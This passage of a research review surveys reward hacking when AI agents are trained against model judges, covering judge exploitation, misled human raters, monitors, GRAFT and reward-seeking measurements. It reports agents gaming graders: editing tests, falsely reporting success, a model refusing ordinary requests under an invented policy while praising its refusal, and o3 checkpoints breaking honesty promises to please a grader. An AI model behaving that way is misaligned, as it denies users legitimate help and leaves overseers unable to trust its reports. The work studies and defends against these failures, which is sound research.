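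The researchers then gave an AI agent the training logs without the separate rubric scores and asked it to find when the hacking began. The best version of the agent did this to within 20 steps on average by comparing early responses with late ones. Simpler monitors that read responses from one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six cases.

### A stronger judge, and a stronger reference

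In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI examined the flaws that judges have naturally, which are harder to study than an artificial bonus. They compared two ordinary judges, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the rubric criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met and asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the response really met them. They counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three models judged it unmet, so the true error rates are probably higher than the measured ones.

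With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. On an independent medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Before training, the two judges' rates of agreement with the panel on medical criteria had differed by only nine points.

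This is good evidence that a better judge reduces exploitation, at least over a few hundred steps, but only if the panel is hard to deceive. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it is. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others also learned from the larger model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

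On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of judge were hard to tell apart. The largest direct judge, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-OSS-120B at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached 0.859. In training they had very different effects:

| Judge used in training | Scores from that judge | Scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Rose to the maximum or close to it | Rose, then fell sharply |
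| Direct, with rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B | Rose to high levels | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Rose almost to the maximum | Kept rising, fastest after step 700 to 1,000 |

Larger direct judges delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. Going by the scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers then read the responses and found that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing a made-up policy, and to add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. They inspected more than 100 examples, and it did this in all of them. GPT-OSS-120B gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a different judge with a different scoring method. On the creative-writing part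 of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's responses to those of a baseline model 89.6% of the time, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Comparing two verdicts, as *SeekJudge* does, would have found no gap in this experiment, because both judges accepted the same bad responses. This happened partly because the small judges had learned to reason like the reference judge. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the larger model's reasoning, the models exploited those judges but no longer scored well with GPT-OSS-120B. A reference judge is therefore more informative if it plays no part in training the judge that supplies the reward, though GPT-4.1 played no part either and still accepted the trick. Programmed checks of a computer's final state would reject an agent that refused the task. Open-ended writing has no such check, so a person has to read a sample of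 the responses.

### Whether people are open to the same exploitation

The best-known evidence that models learn to mislead people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People didn't supply the rewards directly. For the questions, a reward model trained on human judgments did so. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that people tended to write. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. Their false-positive rates rose in every setting:

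| Setting | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' work after training, but its correctness hardly changed. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more mistakes than before, depending on the setting.

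Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found faults in the study's code that cast doubt on whether its results reflect normal training. The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model saw no story at all. Training could not reward correct answers, so it rewarded arguments that sounded right. In the setting with a general reward model, the three restored the full stories and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of hacking. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it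 may not be the only cause of the original hacking. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

In the LessWrong version of the post, Wen and colleagues defend their design by saying that many developers cut long inputs and that real raters lack the time to check a long article. The second point applies to agents to some extent. A rater who sees a recording of a flight booking but not the airline's records is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the grader has the facts. The repaired version suggests that honest work is rewarded once those facts are supplied.

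People may still be harder to exploit than a fixed judge. They can notice that the same odd message keeps appearing and change their standards, while a fixed judge model applies the same flawed standard to every run. None of these experiments tested this, because none had people scoring runs throughout training. Cursor's live training came closest, and its agent exploited the rules that turned users' reactions into rewards.

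### Removing the problem or delaying it

The evidence on whether better judges prevent hacking is mixed. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, larger direct judges only delayed it. Scale AI found no growing exploitation of its strong rubric judge, but the published comparison runs only to about step 450, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' models discovered their most effective trick after step 700. These step counts aren't directly comparable because the steps differ in size between the two experiments. Still, Scale AI's strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that later accepted the invented refusals.

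The formulas of Lyu and colleagues suggest when each outcome should occur. If a flaw becomes common after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, halving the rate at which the judge accepts it will roughly double the time this takes. If the judge accepts the flaw less often than it accepts ordinary attempts, training makes the flaw rarer. On a task where ordinary attempts earn a reward 2% of the time, this requires a false-positive rate below 2% for that flaw. Few current judges are likely to be that strict on convincing failures. As the agent gets better at the task, ordinary attempts earn more rewards, so the judge can make more errors without encouraging the flaw.

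A better agent may produce failures that are harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that went from catching 68% of failures to catching 17% as the model it graded became stronger. A judge that is strict enough at the start of training may therefore be too lenient later.

Researchers could test whether better judges prevent this exploitation or only delay it by training copies of one agent against judges of increasing strength, for several times as many steps as the weakest judge takes to fail. If better judges only delay it, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the agent's real success rate will eventually open with every judge, but later with the stronger ones. If they prevent it, the gap will stay flat however long training continues. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with a more capable agent, and to run each combination of agent and judge more than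 once, because chance affects whether an agent finds a flaw. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten otherwise identical training runs collapsed.

People would have to inspect the results, since a stronger reference judge may accept the same failures. With four judges and three training runs for each, reading 100 accepted attempts at ten points in each training run would take 1,000 hours at five minutes per attempt. Programmed checks could reduce the work by finding the accepted attempts that really failed, but only on tasks where the final state of the computer shows whether the agent succeeded.

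## Ways to reduce the effect of a judge's errors

If no judge rejects every convincing failure, a developer has to decide whether to train with an imperfect one. Some researchers think this is usually fine, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) state that view in their titles. In the first paper's programming experiments, however, a small judge recognised most of the correct programs but also accepted many wrong ones, and high recall alone didn't make its rewards useful. The second paper tested whether a cheap judge's agreement with a stronger one predicts how well the trained model performs, but didn't examine which errors do harm.

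A remedy for a judge's errors may introduce new errors. For example, a judge that demands more proof may reject more real successes, and a penalty for one kind of cheating may encourage another. Whether this happens depends on what the remedy changes: the evidence available to the judge, how the judge reaches a verdict, the judge itself, or how training uses the verdict.

### Inspecting the result

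Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, have a second agent look for evidence after the first has finished. One of their tasks is to take two photos with a phone. The agent's screenshots may never show whether the phone saved them, so even a careful person couldn't tell. ProRe works as follows:

1. A general language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, works out what should be true if the task succeeded, and writes an inspection task such as "retrieve the newly taken photos".
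2. An agent trained to operate phones carries out the inspection, here by opening the gallery.
3. That agent summarises the original run and its own findings as short claims.
4. The language model discards irrelevant claims, checks whether the rest confirm or contradict one another, and gives a verdict.

Inspection is easier than the task itself. On one set of phone tasks, inspection took an average of 6.2 steps, while the task took 14.7. For the flight change, the inspector would open the customer's list of bookings and read the date.

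Over more than 3,000 runs, ProRe agreed with the benchmarks' programmed checks 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the run. The gain was largest for an agent that rarely succeeded, which is the case that matters most for training. That agent completed only 7.9% of its tasks, and ProRe reached an F1 score of 66.7% on its runs, while no other judge exceeded 25%.

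Dai and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. Their published percentages fit a set of 116 runs, of which 55 failed and 61 succeeded:

| Version | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the run only | 9 | 4 |
| Adds a planned inspection | 2 | 8 |
| Also compares the claims | 4 | 4 |
| Also repeats the inspection | 3 | 3 |

The second row fits the sceptics' view, because inspection alone removed seven wrong acceptances but added four wrong rejections. The complete system made fewer errors of both kinds, so better evidence can reduce errors as well as replace one kind with the other, though the numbers are small.

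The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the inspector. Without inspection, the judge was right on 88.8% of these runs. With three of the five inspectors that Dai and colleagues tried, accuracy fell to between 85.7% and 88.3%. An inspector that opens the wrong page may mislead the judge. Dai and colleagues suggest using one model as both agent and inspector, so that the two improve together. But a model that misunderstands an application while doing the task may misunderstand it in the same way when checking.

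Inspecting a final state can also change it. Wang, Lu and colleagues, who trained the VeriCUA judge, allow only one inspection of each final state. ProRe avoids this problem by replaying the agent's actions on several copies of the phone, which works for a simulated phone but not for a real airline booking.

ProRe costs about six cents per task, nearly five times as much as a verdict from the GPT-4.1 judge in *OpenWebRL*. Dai and colleagues used it to decide when an agent should stop retrying a task, not to train an agent. This raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%, up to 3.9 points higher than with other judges.

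### Asking the agent for proof

*SmartSnap* (2025), by the Tencent team behind *CUARewardBench*, has the agent being trained collect the evidence. When the agent finishes, it submits a closing message and a list of the steps that prove its success. Software then copies each chosen action and its immediate result from the record, so the agent can't invent evidence. If the record contains no good proof, the agent can take extra steps to produce some. For example, after adding a browser extension, it might check that the extension's icon is in the toolbar.

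The judge, DeepSeek-R1, sees only the instruction, the message and the evidence the agent submits, and must assume that anything missing from the evidence didn't happen. It reads the evidence three times, and the run passes only if the judge accepts it at least twice. The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence proves that the task failed, and another 0.8 for success. It loses 1 for a formatting error and a little for submitting too much evidence.

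The team trained agents on 726 Android tasks and tested them on 138 others. They first trained each model to imitate runs by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

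The largest total gain is 26 points, but imitation produced most of it. Reinforcement learning, the only stage that used the judge's rewards, added between 0.3 and 9.4 points. The team did not train a comparison agent with a judge that read whole runs, and did not measure how often their judge was wrong. Another model judge scored the final test. The results show that agents can learn from this reward, but not that it contains fewer errors than an ordinary reward.

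The design's weakness is that the agent chooses what the judge sees. An agent that changed a flight correctly but charged the wrong card could submit the page with the new date and leave out the payment page. The rule about missing evidence should catch this if the judge looks for evidence of which card was charged. By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per run, which may be efficient for simple phone settings but is very little for a booking with four conditions.

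### Requiring several verdicts to agree

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) showed the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, all the screenshots from a run four times, with random sampling, and rewarded the run only if all four verdicts were "success". It also hid the agent's own messages from the judge, because the agent sometimes reported success after failing.

To measure the effect, they labelled a sample of runs by hand, then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge. The published precision and recall fit a sample with 47 real successes, which gives these counts:

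| What the judge saw, and how it decided | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Trained agent's test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and agent's messages, one verdict | 35 | 44 | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only, one verdict | 29 | 25 | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only, four unanimous verdicts | 24 | 15 | 27.2% |

Each stricter version accepted fewer real successes but produced a better agent. Yang, Su and colleagues conclude that false acceptances do more harm than missed successes, probably because a positive reward teaches the agent more specifically what to do. However, the differences in test success are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for this comparison.

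Unanimous voting removed 40% of the false acceptances. If the judge's errors had been independent from one reading to the next, four readings would have removed nearly all of them, since a judge that accepted a given failure 30% of the time would accept it four times in a row less than 1% of the time. Most of the remaining errors must therefore be ones the judge makes repeatedly, which asking again can't correct. Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and in *OSReward* a vote among the three best added only about one point of accuracy.

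The full system, which also generated its own training tasks and later trained on the test tasks without their answers, raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%. On tasks that could be done, success rose more, from 11.3% to 15.8%. But on the 30 impossible tasks, where the agent should say the task can't be done, the published figures imply that success fell from about 90% to 70%. Yang, Su and colleagues suspect that the judge's false acceptances made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible request.

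### Retraining the judge

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the agent changes, so another remedy is to train the judge as well. WebRL, a 2024 method for training web agents, is an early example. According to *SmartSnap*, it used a reward model trained to decide from a site's final state whether a task was complete, which avoided writing a rule for each task. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes how WebRL also changed the agent's tasks during training by generating new ones from earlier runs.

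A reward model like this can keep training on the current policy's runs, so that its training data includes new kinds of failure soon after the agent starts producing them. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent played extremely long rallies when new labels stopped too early. But new runs help only if somebody labels them correctly. If the old judge supplies the labels, the new judge will learn the old one's mistakes.

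WebRL's judge is no longer among the most accurate. When Dai and colleagues reproduced it for phone tasks, it judged 86.9% of runs correctly, compared with 93.7% for ProRe. However, it was designed for websites, and they did not retrain it on the phone agents' runs.

### Watching for hacking during training

A developer can leave the reward unchanged and use a second judge, called a monitor, to look for cheating. Detecting cheating may be easier than judging whether a task succeeded. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld tested such judges in *EvilGenie* (2026, results first released in November 2025), using 154 hard contest-programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the tests, so it could copy the expected answers or edit the test program. The judges then read the problem and the agent's final code.

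On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 missed no known cheating and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. These results cover 290 submissions by two coding agents, but the published rates imply that only four were clear cases of cheating. People reviewed the submissions that a judge or another automatic test had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the count could exclude cheating that every method missed.

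Gabor and colleagues warn that cheating is probably much easier to recognise in a short contest solution than in a large codebase with complicated goals. They cite an experiment in which judges did considerably worse on repairs to real software than on contest problems. A computer-using agent's run is probably more like a software repair than a contest problem.

Detecting hacks also differs from training on the detections. Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using three environments, each with a known fault in its reward. In the coding environment, the model could replace the tests. In the medical one, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and in the biography one, it could earn more by adding facts, true or not. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B,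 ten times in each setting.

In the coding environment, simply penalising flagged answers did not stop hacking in most of the training runs. The researchers then simulated monitors that made random errors. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This fits Gupta and Joshi's distinction between random and systematic errors.

The rewards explain why a random monitor can work even if it misses one hack in ten. A correct program earned 3 points, and code that ran earned another 0.5. The published figures fit a penalty of 3 for a flagged answer. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and the monitor is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

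$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

By the same arithmetic, a model gets more reward from hacking than from honest work if the monitor's accuracy is below about 82%. A real monitor's accuracy can start above this level and fall below it as the model being trained changes. Four monitors with similar accuracy before training led to quite different results. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor finished with a success rate of 19.4%, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3-235B.

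Easier problems also helped. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every training run on the hard problems but in only 60% of those on the easy ones, where honest work earned rewards more often. Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with a more sensitive threshold. They also used a stronger judge or, for probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal activity), dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. They tested these combinations in the other two environments:

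| Environment | Change in hacking with a probe | Change in hacking with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −22.4 points | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | −9 points | −86.2 points |

These changes are relative to training with no monitor. On medical questions, both methods reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In the biography environment, a basic judge had no effect but the improved one stopped the hacking, so the details of the design matter a lot. The experiments used one small model that gave single answers, and the researchers already knew what kind of hacking to look for.

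### Keeping the updates but removing their effect

Critics of penalties argue that punishing only the hacks a monitor detects can make undetected hacks comparatively more rewarding. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that avoids the penalty. GRAFT lets the model learn from flagged runs but stores what it learns in a part of the network that developers later remove.

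GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a frozen model, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. If the monitor doesn't flag a run, both sets learn from it. If the monitor does flag it, only the forget set learns, at double strength. The updates are based on these gradients:

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + \sum_{\text{anchor}} \nabla \ell\Big)$$

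$$g_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss for a run, $\nabla$ is its gradient with respect to the given set of parameters, and $N$ is the total number of runs. In the anchor runs, the model attempts separate tasks that offer no chance to hack, with only the retain set active. This prepares the model to work without the forget set, which developers later delete. Because a flag never lowers a run's reward, the model gains nothing by avoiding flags.

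In the main experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one. When they penalised flagged runs, the model stopped cheating in the way the monitor detected but cheated in another way in about 26% of runs. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of runs during training and in almost none after they deleted the forget set. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than the original model. When both sets learned from every run, the model still cheated in about 22% of runs after one set was deleted, so most of the reduction came from separating the updates.

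It is less clear why this removed kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't see. In the puzzle experiment, those kinds never became common because the model was already earning rewards from the detected kind and had little to gain by finding others. This explanation depends on the model finding the detected kind first. In some smaller experiments, the model used undetected kinds throughout training, and deleting the forget set still reduced them. The forget set may have learned something general about cheating, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this as limited.

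They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate recorded runs of coding agents, half of which cheated. The monitor labelled only one in five of the cheating runs. When the test instructions said to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the original model cheated on about 30%. Without those instructions, the cheating rate stayed below about 5% with most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, and it trained each version only once.

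If the model starts cheating on every attempt, GRAFT has no honest successes to put in the retain set. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget set and be lost with it. In six very simple environments, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method, but it often did worse than penalties on the intended task. Without the anchor runs, performance on that task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments.

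Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used only small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors followed fixed rules, and none was a language model. Those experiments all involved single answers, so nobody has shown that GRAFT works when an agent learns by booking flights or operating a desktop.

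*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to separate the updates without labelled hacks, using a direction in the model's internal activity. In an easy environment, a direction that contrasted vampires with werewolves also reduced hacking to zero. A low rate of hacking in such an environment is therefore weak evidence that the method has identified hacking.

### What people can check

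All these remedies leave some errors in place, and people can estimate how many by reading a random sample of the runs that the judge accepted. Suppose that reviewers read 100 such runs and find 12 failures. The estimated failing share, with a 95% margin of error, is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.12 \pm 0.06$$

About 12% of the runs the judge accepted failed, give or take 6 points. This rate is one minus the judge's precision, not its false-positive rate. At five minutes per run, the audit takes a little over eight hours.

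Reviewers' mistakes also bias the estimate. If reviewers mislabel 5% of successes and 5% of failures, they will report about 5 failures per 100 runs even when there are none. A reported failure rate of 12% would then mean a true rate of about 8%. Letting reviewers see the final state, as ProRe does for its judge, would probably improve the estimate more than giving them more runs to read.

An audit's results apply only to the policy that produced the runs. CUAJudge became far more lenient during training, so an early audit would have been falsely reassuring. Developers therefore need to draw a new sample periodically, especially when the judge's pass rate rises quickly. They can also look for flaws that the agent produces often, as Lyu and colleagues recommend with their exposure measure. But small audits will miss modest changes. With 100 runs per audit, a rise from 12% to 20% could easily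 be due to chance, while 400 runs per audit would reveal it.

Reading only the runs on which two judges disagree saves time but misses the errors that both judges make. Suppose that the first judge accepts 1,000 runs, of which 120 failed, and the second judge rejects 50 of those failures along with 30 real successes. Reviewers who read the 80 disputed runs will find 50 failures but miss the other 70, which both judges accepted. Those 70 are also the kind most likely to become more common, since neither judge's feedback discourages the agent from repeating them. Disputed runs are a good place to look for mistakes to correct, but reviewers need a random sample to estimate how many remain.

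When an audit finds failures, developers can raise the judge's threshold, add the failures to its training data, or return to an earlier version of the agent. For a serious mistake such as a false booking, they might stop rewarding that kind of task until they have a programmed check for it.

### A fair comparison

These results come from different agents, tasks and judges, so they can't show which remedy works best. A fair comparison would start with one agent, one set of tasks and one ordinary judge. Researchers would then train one copy of the agent with the judge alone and one with each remedy: live inspection, evidence chosen by the agent, unanimous voting, regular retraining of the judge, penalties for flagged runs, and GRAFT. All seven versions should have the same budget, because an inspection that uses as much of the budget as five verdicts should be compared with a vote based on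 five verdicts.

The tasks should have hidden programmed checks that are not used for the reward or retraining, and people should inspect a random sample of agent runs in case the checks are wrong. Five training runs for each version would make 35 training runs. Reading 100 accepted agent runs from each of the beginning, middle and end of every training run would take 875 hours at five minutes per agent run. The researchers would also have to sample rejected agent runs, because otherwise a remedy that discarded most of the real successes would look better than it is.

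A remedy that only replaced one kind of error with another would not help the agent on new tasks. If it reduced errors overall, the agent would succeed more often on new tasks under the hidden checks, and that advantage would last as training continued. The researchers should also test combinations of remedies, because some, such as live inspection and GRAFT, act on different parts of the process and might prevent different failures.

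## Whether training against a grader makes a model serve the grader

A developer who catches an agent exploiting its judge can correct the judge, penalise the exploit or, as GRAFT does, remove what the agent learned from it. These repairs should work if the agent has learned only that exploit, but they may fail if training has taught it more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user asked for.

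During training, an agent that acts on its beliefs about the grader is hard to tell apart from one that repeats habits that were rewarded. Suppose the judge of the flight change reads only the closing message and the last three screenshots. One agent ends every run with a confident message because such runs have earned rewards before. Another reasons that the judge can't see the payment page, so it doesn't check the card. If both learn that a database query will now decide the reward, the second agent starts checking the card at once, while the first carries on as before until further training changes its habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

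Nobody knows how common the second kind of agent will become. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current cheating, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, is somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like a general motive to score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of similar motives and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

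### How far cheating spreads

If cheating teaches a general lesson, a model that learns to cheat on code should also start to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported a case in 2025, and Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed it up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. By their account, the models in Anthropic's experiment that learned to hack coding tasks used in the company's own training went on to misbehave in unrelated settings.

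One remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that cheating no longer means disobeying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues also tried it, but their models misbehaved so rarely and the margins of error were so wide that they find it hard to judge whether it worked.

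Another experiment suggests that the spread is limited. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a large set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. The possible hacks were as varied as the researchers could make them, to encourage a broad habit instead of a few memorised tricks. Both models cheated reliably in training, and GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first. Afterwards they also cheated on new tests, including one that involves beating a chess program, and some of the habit carried over to tasks outside coding. Patching a single flaw would therefore not have stopped all the cheating. But the models were far from determined in pursuing reward, since they sometimes passed over obvious shortcuts and generally didn't try very hard to exploit the tasks.

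### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Asking a model whether it would side with its grader or its users doesn't work well, because capable models recognise the question as a test. GPT-5.5, given an open conflict between the two, treated it as a test and wrote the code that users would want. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of putting the conflict in its prompt:

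1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, set in a world where the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority may be the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents. The documents describe what each authority prefers, and leave out how AI models respond, so the copy can't simply imitate them.
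3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
4. Both copies attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour in question.

The second authority is included because a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. When the two authorities have opposite preferences, a model that sides with the grader can't be doing so to please the other authority.

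If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and $R_2$ is the rate when the preferences are reversed, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

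They then turned to checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of the training of OpenAI's o3. This training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but must break the promise to complete a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completion and leaders who value honesty, or the reverse:

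| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late model broke its promise most often when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and its grader didn't.

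The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set users, leaders and the law against one another, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model had not just become easier to influence with documents.

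Someone reading the model's reasoning would probably have missed the change. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to hack its rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This supports the view that a model learns something general from hacking, at least on coding tasks.

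The o3 results are the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they come from one company's training run. The documents also had a side effect at the early checkpoint, where both sets made the model break fewer promises than it had before reading either, probably because they drew attention to honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the results by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training for the effect to appear, or o3's training may have been unusual in some way.

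Released models also receive safety training, which the o3 checkpoints lacked. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. A model that has learned what the safety graders reward can score as well as one that shares their aims, so training on those scores can't favor the second model.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Pleasing the grader can work on many kinds of task, unlike a trick for one test suite. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model of this difference. In each run, the AI either reasons about its reward or relies on task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment (a kind of task with its own way of scoring) can carry over to others. In simulations, reasoning about reward could start out very rare and still come to dominate under three conditions: training covered enough environments, the reasoning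 gave an advantage on average, and it carried over at least as well as the task-specific skills.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and tests it across several training pipelines. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether variety has the effect that *Physics of RL* suggests.

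An invented case shows why variety could matter even when the total amount of training stays the same. A developer divides $B$ thousand runs equally among $N$ environments. The agent can learn a separate trick for each environment, or a general habit of working out what the grader checks. Progress in each environment is

$$\text{trick} = \frac{B}{N}\,g_t \qquad\qquad \text{habit} = \frac{B}{N}\,g_h\,\big(1+c(N-1)\big)$$

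where $g_t$ and $g_h$ are the progress per thousand runs, and $c$ is the share of the habit's progress that carries over from each of the other environments. Suppose that the trick is twice as easy to learn, so $g_t = 2$ and $g_h = 1$, that half of the habit's progress carries over, and that the budget is 12,000 runs:

| Environments | Runs in each | Progress on the trick | Progress on the habit |
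|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 2 | 6.5 |

Adding environments slows both kinds of learning in each environment, but it slows learning of the trick far more. If nothing learned in one environment carried over to the others, the trick would keep its two-to-one lead no matter how varied the training was.

The calculation also applies to good habits, such as reading the instructions carefully or checking the result before reporting success. Varied training favours any habit that generalises, but it favours reward-seeking only where that earns more reward than doing the task properly. An accurate grader reduces that advantage, so varied training is probably riskier with lenient judges than with well-tested checks. The experiment with varied hacks doesn't settle the question, because the cheating spread only partially and answering it would require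 a comparison with a model trained on fewer kinds of hack.

### Cheating or a misread instruction

Evidence about motives depends on deciding which runs count as cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three kinds of data-analysis task, each with an optional shortcut. In one, several records came from the same source, such as a user or device, and an agent could look up that source's known results instead of predicting new ones. The shortcut raised the score on a public test but was useless on a hidden one. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the records of each run and decided whether the agent had cheated.

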